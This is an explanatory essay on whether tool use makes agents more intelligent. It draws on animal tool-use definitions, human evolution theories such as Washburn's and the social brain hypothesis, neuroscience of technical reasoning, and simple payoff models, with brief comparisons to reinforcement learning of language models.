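# Tool Use as a Route to Greater Intelligence

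## What it would mean for tools to make agents more intelligent

Tool use means using an outside object, either detached or free to move, to change something else in pursuit of a goal. Scientists once thought only humans did this, but they have since recorded it in apes, monkeys, crows, parrots, dolphins, fish and insects. Engineers have built robots that handle tools, and AI companies train language models (the programs behind chatbots) to run code and query search engines. The old idea that tools make their users more intelligent recurs in all these fields.

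The idea that tools make agents more intelligent is easiest to examine by asking whether environments that reward the use of outside resources select for agents with greater general ability. An agent here is anything that acts towards goals, and outside resources include sticks and stones as well as markers, stored records, machines and software. The answer depends on what counts as using a tool, on whether "ability" includes the help the tool gives, and on whether the comparison is between a user with and without its tool or between ancestors and descendants.

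### What counts as using a tool

Most biologists start from the definition in *Animal Tool Behavior*, a catalogue that Benjamin Beck published in 1980 and revised with Robert Shumaker and Kristina Walkup in 2011. As summarized in *Tool Use Beyond Humans* (Dani and Ramsey, 2025), an animal uses a tool when an external object helps it to change the shape, place or condition of something more efficiently. The thing it changes can be a second object, another living thing or its own body. The animal must hold and directly manipulate the tool during or before use, and must be responsible for orienting it properly.

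Beck's original 1980 definition of tool use counted only unattached objects as tools. The computer scientists St. Amant and Horton (2007), in *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, objected to this restriction. They imagined a bird swinging a hook, tied to a string hanging inside a tube, to catch the handle of a bucket of food. The 1980 definition would count the hook as a tool only if it were loose, although the bird controls a tied hook in much the same way as a loose one. The 2011 version also includes attached objects that the animal can manipulate, a change that Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory*, trace to this argument.

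St. Amant and Horton also offered their own definition, which requires the user to control a freely manipulable external object for one of two purposes. The first is to change a target's physical properties through a "dynamic mechanical interaction", such as striking, prying or probing. The second is to mediate the flow of information, as a gorilla does when it tests the depth of water with a stick. St. Amant later conceded, in Oxford University Press' *On animals and tools*, that the revised Beck definition supersedes this one. The two are still worth comparing because they classify hard cases by different criteria.

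A female digger wasp of the genus *Ammophila* stocks a burrow with paralysed caterpillars, lays an egg on top and fills the shaft. She then picks up a pebble in her jaws and pounds the fill with it. Under the revised Beck definition this is tool use, because she holds a loose object and alters the soil with it. St. Amant and Horton agree, but they say a chimpanzee that pounds a nut on bare ground is not using a tool, because the nut is the thing it wants to open. Both animals strike the ground with a hard object, so the different verdicts depend on the animals' goals, and St. Amant wondered whether wasps have any. The wasp has a goal if a goal is simply what the behaviour achieves for the animal, but if she must represent the goal to herself beforehand, her behaviour at the burrow doesn't show whether she has one.

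A New Caledonian crow that makes a hooked stick and pulls prey out of a hole with it is clearly using a tool under both definitions, because it holds the stick, steers it and moves the prey.

A bird's nest is a harder case, because the bird carries a loose twig and places it with care, making the nest sturdier. St. Amant and Horton point out that this would satisfy Beck's wording on a generous reading of "condition", as would a chimpanzee putting on a lost hat. Their own wording excludes both, because the twig and the hat only end up in a static relation to something else. Shumaker and his co-authors also exclude nests, classing them as construction. Dani and Ramsey's reason for the exclusion is that tool use needs an agent, a tool and a target on which the tool acts, whereas a nest-building bird works directly on its material. These reasons don't depend on how much thought the act takes.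 *Nest building, the forgotten behaviour* (2015) argues that nest building closely resembles tool making and depends on experience, and a biologist can accept this and still exclude nests.

These choices affect the evidence. Colbourne and colleagues counted 201 varieties of tool use in the 2011 catalogue, but only 81 fitted the narrower notion of "tooling", where the user keeps hold of the object while it acts on the target. *Impacted Bones* (2026), on tool use in early human ancestors, warns that a researcher's definition may change both the abilities attributed to a primate and the account of where tool use began. The definitions are even harder to apply to machines. Dani and Ramsey note that the revised Beck definition puts hunting with a rifle in the same class as nest building, partly because the shooter does not handle the bullet. A language model that calls a calculator holds nothing.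 A very loose definition also causes problems. If a robot uses a tool whenever it uses an object to reach a goal, then, as *Robot tool use* observes, the floor under the robot is a tool. It is better to keep the word "tool" for manipulated objects and to speak of "outside resources" when the category has to include written records or software.

### Flexible and stereotyped tool use

The wasp and the crow both meet the definitions of tool use, but for a century observers have disagreed over whether they have anything else in common. In 1898 George and Elizabeth Peckham wrote that their wasp had "improvised a tool and made intelligent use of it". Later writers attributed the behaviour to instinct. Brockmann, in *Tool Use in Digger Wasps*, reviewed how the wasp's relatives close their nests and found that the behaviour could plausibly have evolved in small steps. Many species press soil down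 with the head and jaws. Many of these also use the same movements to press with a stone or clod held in the jaws, and some *Ammophila* pound with a stone and then discard it. *Ammophila* are light, and the stone, which can weigh ten times as much as the wasp, may supply force that the body lacks.

Biologists distinguish stereotyped tool use from flexible tool use, which varies with learning and circumstance. Colbourne and Auersperg (2025), in *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, list the usual marks of stereotyped tool use: every member of the species does it, it develops without social contact, individuals differ little, and it appears only in specific settings. They also argue that the division is too sharp. New Caledonian crows that grow up without seeing an adult use a tool still develop basic stick use, which looks like instinct. But some wild crows also cut stepped tools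 from pandanus leaves, and captive adults that have never made these tools do not make them when given the leaves. One captive crow, Betty, bent a wire into a hook to get food from a tube. Humans are the most flexible tool users known, yet their hands appear to have evolved for handling stone tools. The same animal can evidently inherit a disposition to use tools and also learn a great deal about using them.

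It is hard to tell the two kinds apart by watching the finished behaviour. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) imagines a child who copies a weaverbird's nest step by step. A film would show the child and the bird performing the same actions, even though very different processes produce them. The difference shows in how each responds to something abnormal. Dennett's favourite example is an experiment in which Wilsson played recordings of running water to beavers, and the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. An animal that understood what a dam is for would presumably have looked for a leak.

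### Ability with and without the tool

General ability is performance across many kinds of task, including tasks that played no part in the agent's evolution or training. A transfer test measures it by giving the agent such unfamiliar tasks. Measures that include tool use itself are harder to interpret. Colbourne and Auersperg describe work by Reader, Hager and Laland, who found that tool use across primate species correlated with innovation, social learning, extractive foraging and tactical deception, and proposed a single general intelligence factor on that basis. The factor also predicted performance in laboratory tests, which gives it some independent support, but tool users score highly on it partly because tool use is one of its components.

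Unaided ability is what an agent can do without its tools, and assisted ability is what it can do with them. A clerk with a spreadsheet has high assisted ability at arithmetic but may have only ordinary unaided ability. Assisted ability is usually higher, but not always, because handling a tool can itself be difficult. Colbourne and colleagues cite two studies in which great apes moved food through a vertical maze with traps, some using their fingers and others a stick. Among apes new to the task, only a few of the stick users learned to avoid the traps, in contrast to those that used their fingers. One proposed reason is that the stick users had to divide their attention among the stick, the food and the traps.

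### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who link tools with intelligence may mean that using tools requires intelligence, that having tools makes a user more effective, or that relying on tools to survive selects for more intelligent descendants. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, and each requires different evidence.

People treat tool use as a sign of intelligence because they think it requires intelligence. In *Tool Use for Autonomous Agents* (2005), St. Amant and Wood even recommended analyzing tool use as a way to evaluate the intelligence of artificial agents. But the wasp is a counterexample to the general claim. In their work on New Caledonian crows, Bluff et al. (2007) treat it as widely accepted that tool use does not in itself indicate unusual intelligence, and add that the complexity of a movement is no guide to the complexity of the thinking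 behind it. A narrower claim is more plausible. According to *American crows that excel at tool use activate neural circuits* (2023), advanced cognition is not required for tool use but tends to be common among species that have to learn it.

The claim about effectiveness concerns what someone can do while using a tool. Dennett borrows an example from the psychologist Richard Gregory, who observed that a pair of scissors is both a product and a source of intelligence. The designer has already solved the problem of cutting cloth cleanly, and anyone who uses the scissors benefits from that solution. Dennett concludes that tool use is "a two-way sign of intelligence": it takes some intelligence to recognise and maintain a tool, and the tool confers intelligence on its user. These two points match the claims about requirement and effectiveness respectively. The intelligence conferred, however,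 is assisted ability. Without the scissors, the user returns to his earlier level of ability, unless he has learned something from cutting or long reliance has let some skill of his own lapse. Wild animals provide plainer measures of effectiveness. Bearded capuchin monkeys that crack palm nuts with tools increase their calorie intake by 46%, according to fieldwork by Izar and colleagues cited by Colbourne and Auersperg.

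Dennett's scissors example leaves out a distinction that Gregory draws in *Knowledge in perception and illusion* (1997) between "potential intelligence", which is stored knowledge, and "kinetic intelligence", the active processing that solves a problem on the spot. The more knowledge is available, the less processing a problem demands, although building up useful knowledge itself takes processing. Gregory was writing about vision, but the distinction also applies to tools, since a good tool stores other people's solutions. It can let its user think less, or give a thoughtful user more to work with.

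People who say that tools made humans clever are making the claim about descendants. This claim concerns change over generations, so an individual's success with tools can't establish it. Dennett writes that anthropologists have long recognised that tool use arrived together with a major increase in intelligence. The two could have arrived together because tools drove the increase, because the increase produced the tools, or because something else caused both. Selection for tool use can also act on the body rather than the mind. New Caledonian crows have shorter, straighter bills than most of their relatives and a wider field of binocular vision, which Colbourne and Auersperg interpret as adaptations to handling sticks. To support the claim about descendants, a study would have to show that unaided ability rose on tasks other than tool use, and that it rose because tool use helped their ancestors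 survive or reproduce.

### Selection in nature and in training

Selection is any process that keeps the variants that score better. In nature, individuals vary, offspring inherit some of this variation, and individuals with helpful traits leave more offspring. A crow slightly quicker to judge the right length of stick eats better in a lean season and raises more chicks. If that quickness is heritable, later generations are quicker. Brain tissue also uses energy and takes time to grow, so selection favours extra ability only while its benefits outweigh these demands. Simulated evolution works similarly, with a program that scores a population of virtual agents and breeds from the best.

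Reinforcement learning is training that makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. A language model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. If runs that call a calculator score better, the model learns to call it more often. This process resembles natural selection, as people have long observed of learning in general. Dennett cites the psychologist B. F. Skinner's view that conditioning by reward is continuous with natural selection, in that a learning organism tries out actions and keeps the ones that work, much as organisms that work survive in evolution.

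The analogy fails on inheritance. What a crow learns does not enter its genes, so its chicks inherit at most a readiness to learn. Young New Caledonian crows take a year or more, much of it spent watching their parents, to make pandanus tools as well as adults do. Training changes a single model directly, without death or reproduction, and each adjustment builds on earlier ones. When developers copy the finished model, every copy starts with everything the original learned. Reward training can therefore instill a specific habit of tool use quickly, whereas natural selection can act only through heritable dispositions.

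Also unlike an evolving animal, a model normally saves no energy by losing a skill it no longer needs, because developers usually fix the model's size before this stage of training begins. The skill may still weaken, because training has stopped rewarding it or because other skills use the same internal numbers. For these reasons, a finding about brains in evolving animals is only a hint about trained models.

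### Why the effect could go either way

A simple model shows how tools that help every user can still raise unaided ability in some cases and lower it in others. Let *b* be an agent's unaided ability and *t* the quality of the outside resource it can use. Each unit of ability reduces the payoff by 1. The benefit of ability grows with its square root, so each further unit adds less than the one before. In this model, selection settles on the level of *b* with the highest payoff.

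Suppose first that the resource multiplies what ability achieves:

payoff = 4(1 + *t*)√*b* − *b*

One more unit of ability adds about 2(1 + *t*)/√*b* to the benefit. The best level is where this gain falls to the cost of 1, which gives *b* = 4(1 + *t*)². The best ability is therefore 4 with no resource (*t* = 0) and 16 with *t* = 1. Economists call such a resource a complement because it raises the benefit of extra unaided ability.

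Now suppose that the resource does part of the same work as ability, so that the two add together:

payoff = 4√(*b* + *t*) − *b*

The gain from one more unit is about 2/√(*b* + *t*), which equals 1 when *b* = 4 − *t*. The best ability is again 4 without the resource, but it falls to 3 when *t* = 1 and to zero when *t* = 4. This resource is a substitute, meaning that it lowers the gain from extra unaided ability. Offloading is the usual word for letting an outside resource do mental work that the agent would otherwise do itself.

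The numbers are invented to illustrate that the sign of the effect can differ. They also show why the claim about effectiveness does not establish the claim about descendants. If an agent whose ability is still 4 receives the resource, its payoff rises in both cases before selection has had time to act, from 4 to 12 with the complement and from 4 to about 4.9 with the substitute. An observer who saw only that the tool helped could not tell whether selection would then raise or lower ability.

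Losing the tool later is harmful in both cases too. The agent that evolved with the complement has an unaided ability of 16, compared with its ancestors' 4, but without the tool its payoff is zero, because it still bears the burden of ability that only the tool made worthwhile. It would score higher than its ancestors on a test of unaided ability but have fewer surviving offspring.

Resources are seldom pure substitutes for skill or pure complements to it. A calculator substitutes for skill at long division and may complement skill at framing a problem, so its effect on general ability depends on which tasks the environment rewards.

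There are four main views of how these effects combine. The first is that tools mainly complemented intelligence, so ancestors who depended on them were selected for better minds, which in turn led to better tools. The second is that intelligence grew for other reasons, and intelligent animals can use tools when their bodies and surroundings allow it. The third is that outside resources take over work that agents would otherwise do themselves, which weakens the pressure from selection or training to build ability inside them. The fourth is that tools have no fixed effect, and ability grows where rivals keep raising the standard, where tasks vary too much for one routine to suffice, or where a culture passes on skills worth the effort of learning.

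## The view that tool use drove the growth of intelligence

The idea that tools shaped the human mind is almost as old as the theory of natural selection. Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at that theory independently of Charles Darwin, observed in an 1864 lecture that tools, weapons and clothing shield the human body from direct selection. In *All the hominins made tools*, Hawks quotes Wallace's conclusion that humans had since kept pace with a changing world "by an advance in mind, rather than by a change in body".

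Darwin thought that tools had changed the body too. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he called the free use of the hands "partly the cause and partly the result" of upright posture. He suggested that early males had large canine teeth, which shrank along with the jaws as the males began fighting with stones and clubs. Elsewhere in the book he imagined a clever member of a tribe who invents a new snare or weapon. The others copy it, the tribe grows and displaces its neighbours, and the larger tribe is more likely to produce another inventor.

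### Washburn's argument from fossils

The American anthropologist Sherwood Washburn gave the idea its best-known form in *Tools and Human Evolution*, a 1960 article in Scientific American. He argued that upright animals with small brains already made and used tools, and that the success of these tools changed what selection favoured. Earlier scholars had assumed that humans evolved almost to their present form before they discovered tools. Elmore (1988), in *The Coevolution of the Hominid Brain and Tools*, quotes Washburn's claim that "the success of the simplest tools" set human evolution on its course.

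*Human Evolution and Culture* (Washburn and Howell, 1960) used evidence from skulls to put the brain volume of chimpanzees at 350–450 cubic centimetres, that of australopithecines (early upright relatives of humans) at 450–550, and that of modern humans at 1,200–1,500. Washburn and Howell believed that toolmaking began when brains were still no larger than an ape's, so the roughly threefold growth came afterwards. That order rules out the older view that a large brain came first. It doesn't show that tools caused the growth, because upright walking also preceded the large brain. Washburn and Howell thought it might be meaningless to discuss walking and tools separately.

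Washburn later described the process as feedback. Washburn and Harding (1975), in *Evolution and Human Nature*, argue that the brain evolved together with the activities it controlled, and that selection for skilled performance enlarged the areas for manual skill and speech. They add that chimpanzees throw sticks and rocks but don't pile up rocks and practise, while human children spend years on games that train them to use a spear or bow before they need the skill. If survival depended on such practice, they argue, selection may have favoured slower maturation, which left more time to learn.

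### Hidden food and long sequences of actions

In 1977 the anthropologists Sue Taylor Parker and Kathleen Gibson drew attention to extractive foraging, which Gunst (2008), following them, defines as finding and obtaining food that an animal must first remove from the surrounding plant material. Cracking a nut or digging a grub out of wood requires more coordination and perceptual learning than plucking fruit.

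Parker and Gibson proposed that seasonal reliance on hidden food selected for a kind of intelligence that the psychologist Jean Piaget had described in infants early in their second year, who vary their actions on an object to find out what happens. They thought that this intelligence arose twice, once in the ancestors of capuchin monkeys and once in those of apes and humans, and that intelligent tool use was a result of it, not its cause. Their account differs little from Washburn's where only a tool will open the food, because selection for getting at the food is then also selection for skill with tools.

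The extractive foraging hypothesis lost ground in 1992, when Robin Dunbar concluded that evidence from primates supported a link between intelligence and group size, but not between intelligence and extractive foraging. Parker (2015) returned to that conclusion in *Re-evaluating the extractive foraging hypothesis*. By then, Dunbar's comparative work had made the social explanation the consensus in anthropology, according to Stout (2018) in *Human Brain Evolution*.

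Richard Byrne helped develop the social explanation but doubted that it explained every increase in intelligence. *The Technical Intelligence hypothesis* (1997), a chapter in a volume he edited with Andrew Whiten, raises the possibility that intellectual capacity rose at several points on the line leading to humans, each time for a different reason. Byrne (2018) still called clear evidence for the social explanation elusive.

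In *Is there a link between the crafting of tools and the evolution of cognition?*, Taylor and Gray (2014) describe the technical intelligence hypothesis as the idea that selection favours intelligence where animals have to organise many successive operations efficiently. Tool manufacture and extractive foraging are two such cases. Byrne had studied mountain gorillas, which make no tools in the wild but fold stinging nettles in a series of steps before eating them.

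### The argument in premises

Put together, these authors offer an argument with six premises:

1. Tools give access to rich food, or to protection, that an animal could not otherwise get.
2. Individuals who make and use tools better get more of these benefits and leave more offspring.
3. Making and using tools draws on planning, causal understanding and fine motor control.
4. Individuals differ in these abilities, and their offspring inherit some of the difference.
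5. The same abilities help with tasks that involve no tools.
6. Better minds make better tools, which raises the reward for ability and starts the cycle again.

No single author argues for all six. Parker and Gibson argue for the importance of food, and Washburn for the importance of defence and hunting. Darwin supplies the link to survival with a general rule that the individuals who best perform a habitual, useful action tend to survive in greater numbers. Nobody has measured this in human ancestors. Capuchins benefit from the extra calories they get by cracking nuts with tools, but this doesn't show that the cleverer nut-crackers raise more young.

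The archaeologist Thomas Wynn, who did much of the research on the mental demands of toolmaking, argued in 1979 that the symmetrical stone hand axes of about 300,000 years ago required a form of reasoning that Piaget had found only in older children. A decade later, he and the primatologist William McGrew concluded that the earliest stone tools then known required no more than an ape's abilities. Similarly, Washburn and Harding write that a modern person can learn to make the earliest tools in an afternoon but needs months to learn to make a good hand axe. If so, the first tools can't have demanded much intelligence, and they could have started the cycle only if using simple tools slightly better already brought a worthwhile benefit.

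Darwin opened his book by asking whether people vary in their mental faculties and whether they pass those variations on. Later authors mostly assume that both are true of tool skills. Darwin also allowed that the effects of using or not using a faculty could be inherited. Biologists have since abandoned that idea in this form, so the argument now has to rest on inborn differences in aptitude.

Washburn argues for a feedback between tool use and intelligence. Elmore tries to support this with counts of the blows needed to make each type of stone tool. The counts rise from three or four for the oldest tools to about a hundred for those associated with Neanderthals, and brains grew over the same long period. But the same pattern would appear if brains grew for social reasons and better tools followed.

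### How far the cycle would run

A feedback cycle of this kind can stall instead of producing growth without limit. In the earlier model of a tool that complements ability, selection settles on an unaided ability of *b* = 4(1 + *t*)², where *t* is the quality of the tool. Now suppose that tool quality is proportional to the population's average ability, so that *t* = *kb*, where *k* measures how much an increase in ability improves the tools.

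Ability starts at *b* = 4, the best level without tools. If *k* = 0.04, tools raise it to about 5.4, and the better minds then make better tools, which raise it to about 5.9. The steps keep shrinking, and ability never passes 6.25. If *k* = 0.1, ability goes from 4 to 7.8, 12.7, 20.7 and 37.6, and the steps keep growing. Ability levels off only if *k* is at most 1/16, because it stops changing where *b* = 4(1 + *kb*)², and that equation has no real solution when *k* is larger.

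The numbers are again invented, but the possibility of a stall matters for interpreting the fossil record. Washburn and Harding acknowledge that the earliest stone tools grew no more complex over some two million years, and that hand axes then changed little for hundreds of thousands of years. They suggest that progress in wooden tools may have left no trace. Another possibility is that the cycle had stalled and something else had to restart it, such as better teaching, which would increase the benefit of each gain in ability, or a richer diet, which would make it easier to meet the energy needs of brain tissue. Tool use would then explain only part of the growth in intelligence.

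### From skill with tools to general ability

Most of these authors assume that skill with tools led to ability at everything else, and this is the step most open to doubt. Washburn's own evidence about the brain leaves it uncertain. In another passage that Elmore quotes, he points out that the area controlling the thumb is larger in humans than in apes, as one would expect if tools had selected for better hands. Washburn and Harding write that the human brain makes certain "classes of learning extremely easy", which would fit a set of special aptitudes. They also report that the frontal lobes, the cerebellum and several deeper structures all expanded. This fits a general improvement better, although the size of a structure is weak evidence of what it does.

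A specialised skill is also easier to evolve than a general capacity. It reliably solves a known problem with little extra brain tissue, while a general capacity needs more tissue and has less certain benefits. Supporters of the view therefore have to explain why dependence on tools would favour a general capacity.

Supporters of this view can best answer that tool tasks vary too much for fixed routines. *Learning curves and teaching when acquiring nut-cracking in humans and chimpanzees* (Boesch, Bombjaková and colleagues, 2019) describes what it takes to open the very hard *Panda* nut. The best hammer depends on the nut, the anvil and what is available nearby. The animal often has to fetch a hammer from out of sight, turn the nut to reach each of its three kernels, and hit hard enough to crack the shell without smashing the contents. An animal that could reason about weight, hardness and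 force would need far fewer rules than one with a separate rule for each situation. But that reasoning concerns physical objects, and it might not help at all in judging a rival's intentions.

### Technical reasoning and the left area PF

The French psychologist François Osiurak and his collaborators have studied this kind of reasoning. They call it technical reasoning, meaning reasoning about the physical properties of objects using mechanical knowledge that people pick up by handling things. It is causal because it predicts what will happen, and analogical because it carries over from one situation to another. Someone who wants to cut a tomato first thinks of something sharp and solid enough, then looks for an object that fits. The reasoning produces a mental simulation of the cutting, which guides the hand.

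The first evidence came from people with damage to the left side of the brain. *How Our Cognition Shapes and Is Shaped by Technology* (Osiurak, Navarro and Reynaud, 2018) describes patients who rub a hammer on a nail instead of striking it. These patients also have trouble with tools they have never used before, for example when they have to bend a wire into a hook to pull something out of a box. An older explanation, that they had lost their stored movements for familiar tools, doesn't account for this second difficulty, because nobody has a stored movement for an unfamiliar tool. Studies of brain lesions link both difficulties to the lower part of the left parietal lobe, especially a small region called area PF.

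In *Shaping the physical world to our ends through the left PF technical-cognition area*, Osiurak, Federico and colleagues (2025) then used brain scans to test whether this region is active during all physical problems, and only those. In one experiment, 34 people saw a red cube trapped in a glass box, worked out how to move it to a new position, and chose which of two tools could move it there. In a second, 35 other people judged physical situations that involved no tool use, such as pouring water, and picked endings for cartoon stories. They also solved pattern puzzles adapted from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test that predicts general intelligence.

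Left area PF was more active during the tool problems, the other physical problems and the cartoons than during the control tasks. All three depended on a physical event. The difference was not significant for the pattern puzzles. These puzzles were also harder than their control task, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the activity in the other tasks.

These results suggest a faculty broader than tool use but narrower than general ability. If toolmaking selected for this faculty, the benefit would have extended to tasks such as building a shelter or judging whether a rock will fall. The pattern puzzles were the experiments' closest test of general ability, and their results don't support the wider claim that toolmaking selected for general ability.

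The case for a wholly separate faculty is not conclusive either. Osiurak and colleagues cite a factor analysis of 245 people in which technical and pattern tasks came out as independent. But the method they name, varimax rotation, always produces uncorrelated factors. It can show that the tasks fall into two groups, but not that people who are good at one kind are no better than average at the other. In the scans, the pattern puzzles and the physical problems without tools also activated several of the same regions outside area PF. Other researchers have often found area PF active in tasks with no physical content, including language tasks, which the study acknowledges as a limitation. Most likely, the faculty is partly specialised and works alongside more general ones. This evidence does not show what kind of selection produced it.

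The patient studies also limit the premise that tool use is mentally demanding. Osiurak and colleagues report that damage to the left parietal region impairs the use of physical tools but not of devices with an interface, such as a touchscreen. People with Parkinson's disease can show the opposite pattern. With interface devices, the designer has already done the technical reasoning, so the user only has to learn which action produces which effect. Evidence that using hammers and hooks is mentally demanding therefore doesn't apply to every outside resource.

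### Toolmaking, language and teaching

The archaeologist Dietrich Stout argues that toolmaking shares brain mechanisms with language and teaching, so selection for one could improve the others. Taylor and Gray describe scans by Stout and his colleagues in which making hand axes engaged areas that coordinate nested sequences of actions, while making simpler stone flakes did not. Sentences are also nested, with phrases inside phrases. Osiurak and his co-workers allow for some overlap. They suggest that part of the left frontal lobe combines constraints in both tool use and language, but say the idea still needs solid experimental proof.

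Stout's work among the stone adze makers of Langda in New Guinea links toolmaking with teaching. Boesch and colleagues cite his finding that apprentices there make much shorter adze heads than experts do for at least five years, despite constant advice. The adze makers do almost all their work in groups. A good toolmaker in such a community has to be able to follow demonstrations and accept correction, and can use the same abilities to learn anything else the group knows. Learning from others seems a more promising route from tools to general ability than technical reasoning alone.

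The overlap between toolmaking and language also weakens the claim that tools drove the growth of intelligence. If the two share brain areas, those areas may have evolved because people needed to talk or deal with one another, and toolmakers may have put them to a new use. Taylor and Gray make this point about the brain scans, which show brain activity in modern people as they chip stone but can't show what the active areas evolved for. They think it highly likely that the pressures combined in the human line, with better tools and more social living each promoting the other.

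### What the view predicts

If this view is correct, lineages that came to depend on tools should have larger brains relative to body size than their nearest relatives. The growth would have to extend beyond the areas for hand control and physical reasoning to suggest greater general ability rather than a specialised skill.

Comparing closely related species tests this view more directly. Taylor and Gray count 70 species besides humans that make tools, but only chimpanzees, orangutans and New Caledonian crows "craft" them, reshaping the material in several steps. Chimpanzees are a weak test because they live in large groups, so social life could explain their abilities instead. Orangutans and New Caledonian crows are much less social. If both have abilities that chimpanzees and humans share but their own non-crafting relatives lack, crafting tools is the more likely cause. Taylor and Gray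 judged the evidence up to 2014 "at best equivocal".

Even a clear difference would leave the direction of cause open to argument. *The conditions for tool use in primates* (van Schaik, 1999) treats intelligence as one of the conditions that make tool use possible. Gorillas are also an awkward comparison because they don't craft tools, but on Byrne's version of the hypothesis their elaborate food preparation should have selected for the same abilities. A failure to find a gap between gorillas and chimpanzees therefore counts against Washburn more than against Byrne.

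Boesch and colleagues tested a different claim with the same name. It holds that humans have special technical abilities and should therefore learn a difficult technique faster than chimpanzees. They compared *Panda* nut-cracking among Mbendjele foragers in the Republic of Congo and chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire. The chimpanzees reached adult speed at about age 10 and the humans at about 40, and the chimpanzees were still earlier after a correction for the slower human life cycle. Adults of the two species did not differ significantly in efficiency. These results count against a human advantage in learning each technique. They are weaker evidence about how intelligence evolved, because the Mbendjele used metal blades as anvils and people have many more techniques to learn.

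If tool use drove the growth of human intelligence, dependence on tools should have come before the main growth of the brain, and later improvements in tools and brains should have followed one another. Long periods of brain growth with no change in tools would count against this view. But supporters could attribute almost any such gap to wooden tools that have been lost, so the fossil record alone is unlikely to refute it.

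Artificial agents allow a cleaner test because an experimenter can take the tools away. Two initially identical groups of agents would receive the same amount of training or simulated evolution, one in a world with usable tools and the other in a world without them. Both would then face unfamiliar tasks with no tools available. If the view is right, the group that had tools should score higher, and the gap should be wider when agents had to build their tools than when they found them ready-made. The training tasks in the world without tools would have to be just as hard and varied as those in the other world, because otherwise a higher score might show only that difficult worlds produce more capable agents.

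## The view that tool use is a by-product of intelligence

In *The social function of intellect*, the British psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976) argued that apes and humans became clever by dealing with others of their own species. He doubted that wild apes need their intelligence most when they use tools, as they should if tools drove its growth. Other researchers have credited diet or a changing environment. On all these accounts, something other than tools selected for intelligence, and tool use followed once clever animals turned their attention to objects.

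### Humphrey and the social brain

Humphrey assumed that natural selection removes abilities an animal doesn't need. Yet apes in laboratories solved problems by a kind of reasoning he had never heard of them using in the wild. He called it creative intellect, the ability to infer what will follow from a new combination of events, and distinguished it from learning that what happened before will happen again.

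Humphrey thought tool use mostly needs the simpler kind of learning. The primatologist Geza Teleki had tried to fish for termites as chimpanzees do. He couldn't work out in advance which probe to use, where to insert it or how to move it, and had to learn by trial and error or by copying an experienced chimpanzee called Leakey. The rest of an ape's day seemed no harder to Humphrey, who spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains. The gorillas he saw had plentiful food and few predators, and did little but eat, sleep and play.

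Social life is harder because other animals respond, so an animal that wants to change a rival's behaviour has to plan for several possible replies to each move, as a chess player does. Because rivals belong to the same breeding population, the next generation will face cleverer opponents if the cleverer animals have more offspring. A nut, by contrast, gets no harder to crack as monkeys get better at cracking it. Humphrey called this process of rising social difficulty a ratchet, and expected it to stop when settling disputes took up too much time.

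On this account, tool use comes later, when animals use minds suited to social life to deal with objects. Humphrey suggested that farming may have begun this way, since plants respond to a gardener's care and the gardener adjusts to them in turn. But he also thought technology contributed indirectly to the growth of intelligence. Young apes need time to learn techniques and older animals to learn them from, so useful techniques favour groups in which the young live alongside their elders. Members of such groups quarrel over food and mates, and these quarrels select for social skill.

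Humphrey's observation of easy lives is weak evidence, because selection can act mainly in rare bad years, which a visitor is unlikely to see in two months. Comparing species is a better test, and Humphrey himself named two awkward cases. Wolves have complex societies but did not seem to him correspondingly intelligent, and orangutans are intelligent but less social.

Dunbar's link between intelligence and group size in primates became the main support for the social brain hypothesis. He used the neocortex ratio as a stand-in for intelligence. This is the volume of the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Seed, Emery and Clayton (2009), in *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes*, review tests of the hypothesis up to that year. In primate species with relatively large neocortices, a male's rank predicts his mating success less well,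 perhaps because clever males get round stronger ones. But in birds, brain size had no clear relationship with group size. The birds with the largest relative brain sizes keep one mate for years or raise chicks cooperatively.

The social explanation also assumes that skill in dealing with companions carries over to objects. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, argue that the two kinds of skill often evolve separately. Dogs are outstanding at reading human gestures, but they do no better on physical problems than many other mammals and birds, and wolves are better than dogs at using causal cues to find hidden food. Social demands can therefore improve social skills without making an animal good with objects.

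### Food and changing conditions

Katharine Milton proposed in 1981 that primate intelligence evolved because it helped primates find tropical plant foods. Fruit trees stay in one place but bear ripe fruit only briefly, so a primate that remembers where and when to look wastes less energy on travel. Remembering this needs no tools, and any later tool use would rely on a brain that had grown because it helped with finding food. Clutton-Brock and Harvey had found that primates that range widely and eat more fruit have larger brains for their body size, which supports the proposal. But leaf-eaters need large guts, which add to their body weight and make their brains look small by comparison. When Dunbar corrected range size for body size, he found no relationship between range size and the neocortex ratio.

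Seed and colleagues respond to Dunbar's negative result on extractive foraging by pointing out that Parker and Gibson had stressed hidden food together with a varied diet, a combination that calls for many techniques. Chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchins all combine the two and have large brains for their body size.

The cognitive buffer hypothesis holds that changing conditions select for large brains. As Bräuer and colleagues describe it, a large brain helps an animal devise responses to new or unusual challenges. The animal then survives better and breeds for longer, which makes up for the later start to breeding that comes with a large brain.

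A simple calculation shows how much survival must improve to make up for delayed breeding. Suppose a bird breeds once a year from age *a* and survives each year with probability *s*. It can then expect *s*<sup>*a*</sup>/(1 − *s*) breeding seasons. If *s* = 0.5 and the bird starts breeding at age one, it can expect one season. If a larger brain delays breeding until age two, its annual survival must rise to about 0.62 for it to expect the same number. Tool use is one of many responses that could make up for the delay, but only to the extent that it keeps the users alive or increases their breeding.

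Woodpecker finches in the Galápagos fit this idea. They probe for insects with twigs or cactus spines, and Colbourne and Auersperg report that nearly all adults in the arid zone do so in dry periods, when they catch half their prey with tools. Tool use is far rarer in the wet cloud forest, where more prey lives on the surface. But hardship is evidently not the only occasion for tool use. *Tool use as adaptation* (Biro, Haslam and Rutz, 2013) reports that chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle in the Republic of Congo didn't use tools more when their preferred fruits were scarce, but gathered termites, ants and honey with tools whenever these were available.

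### Similar intelligence in crows and apes

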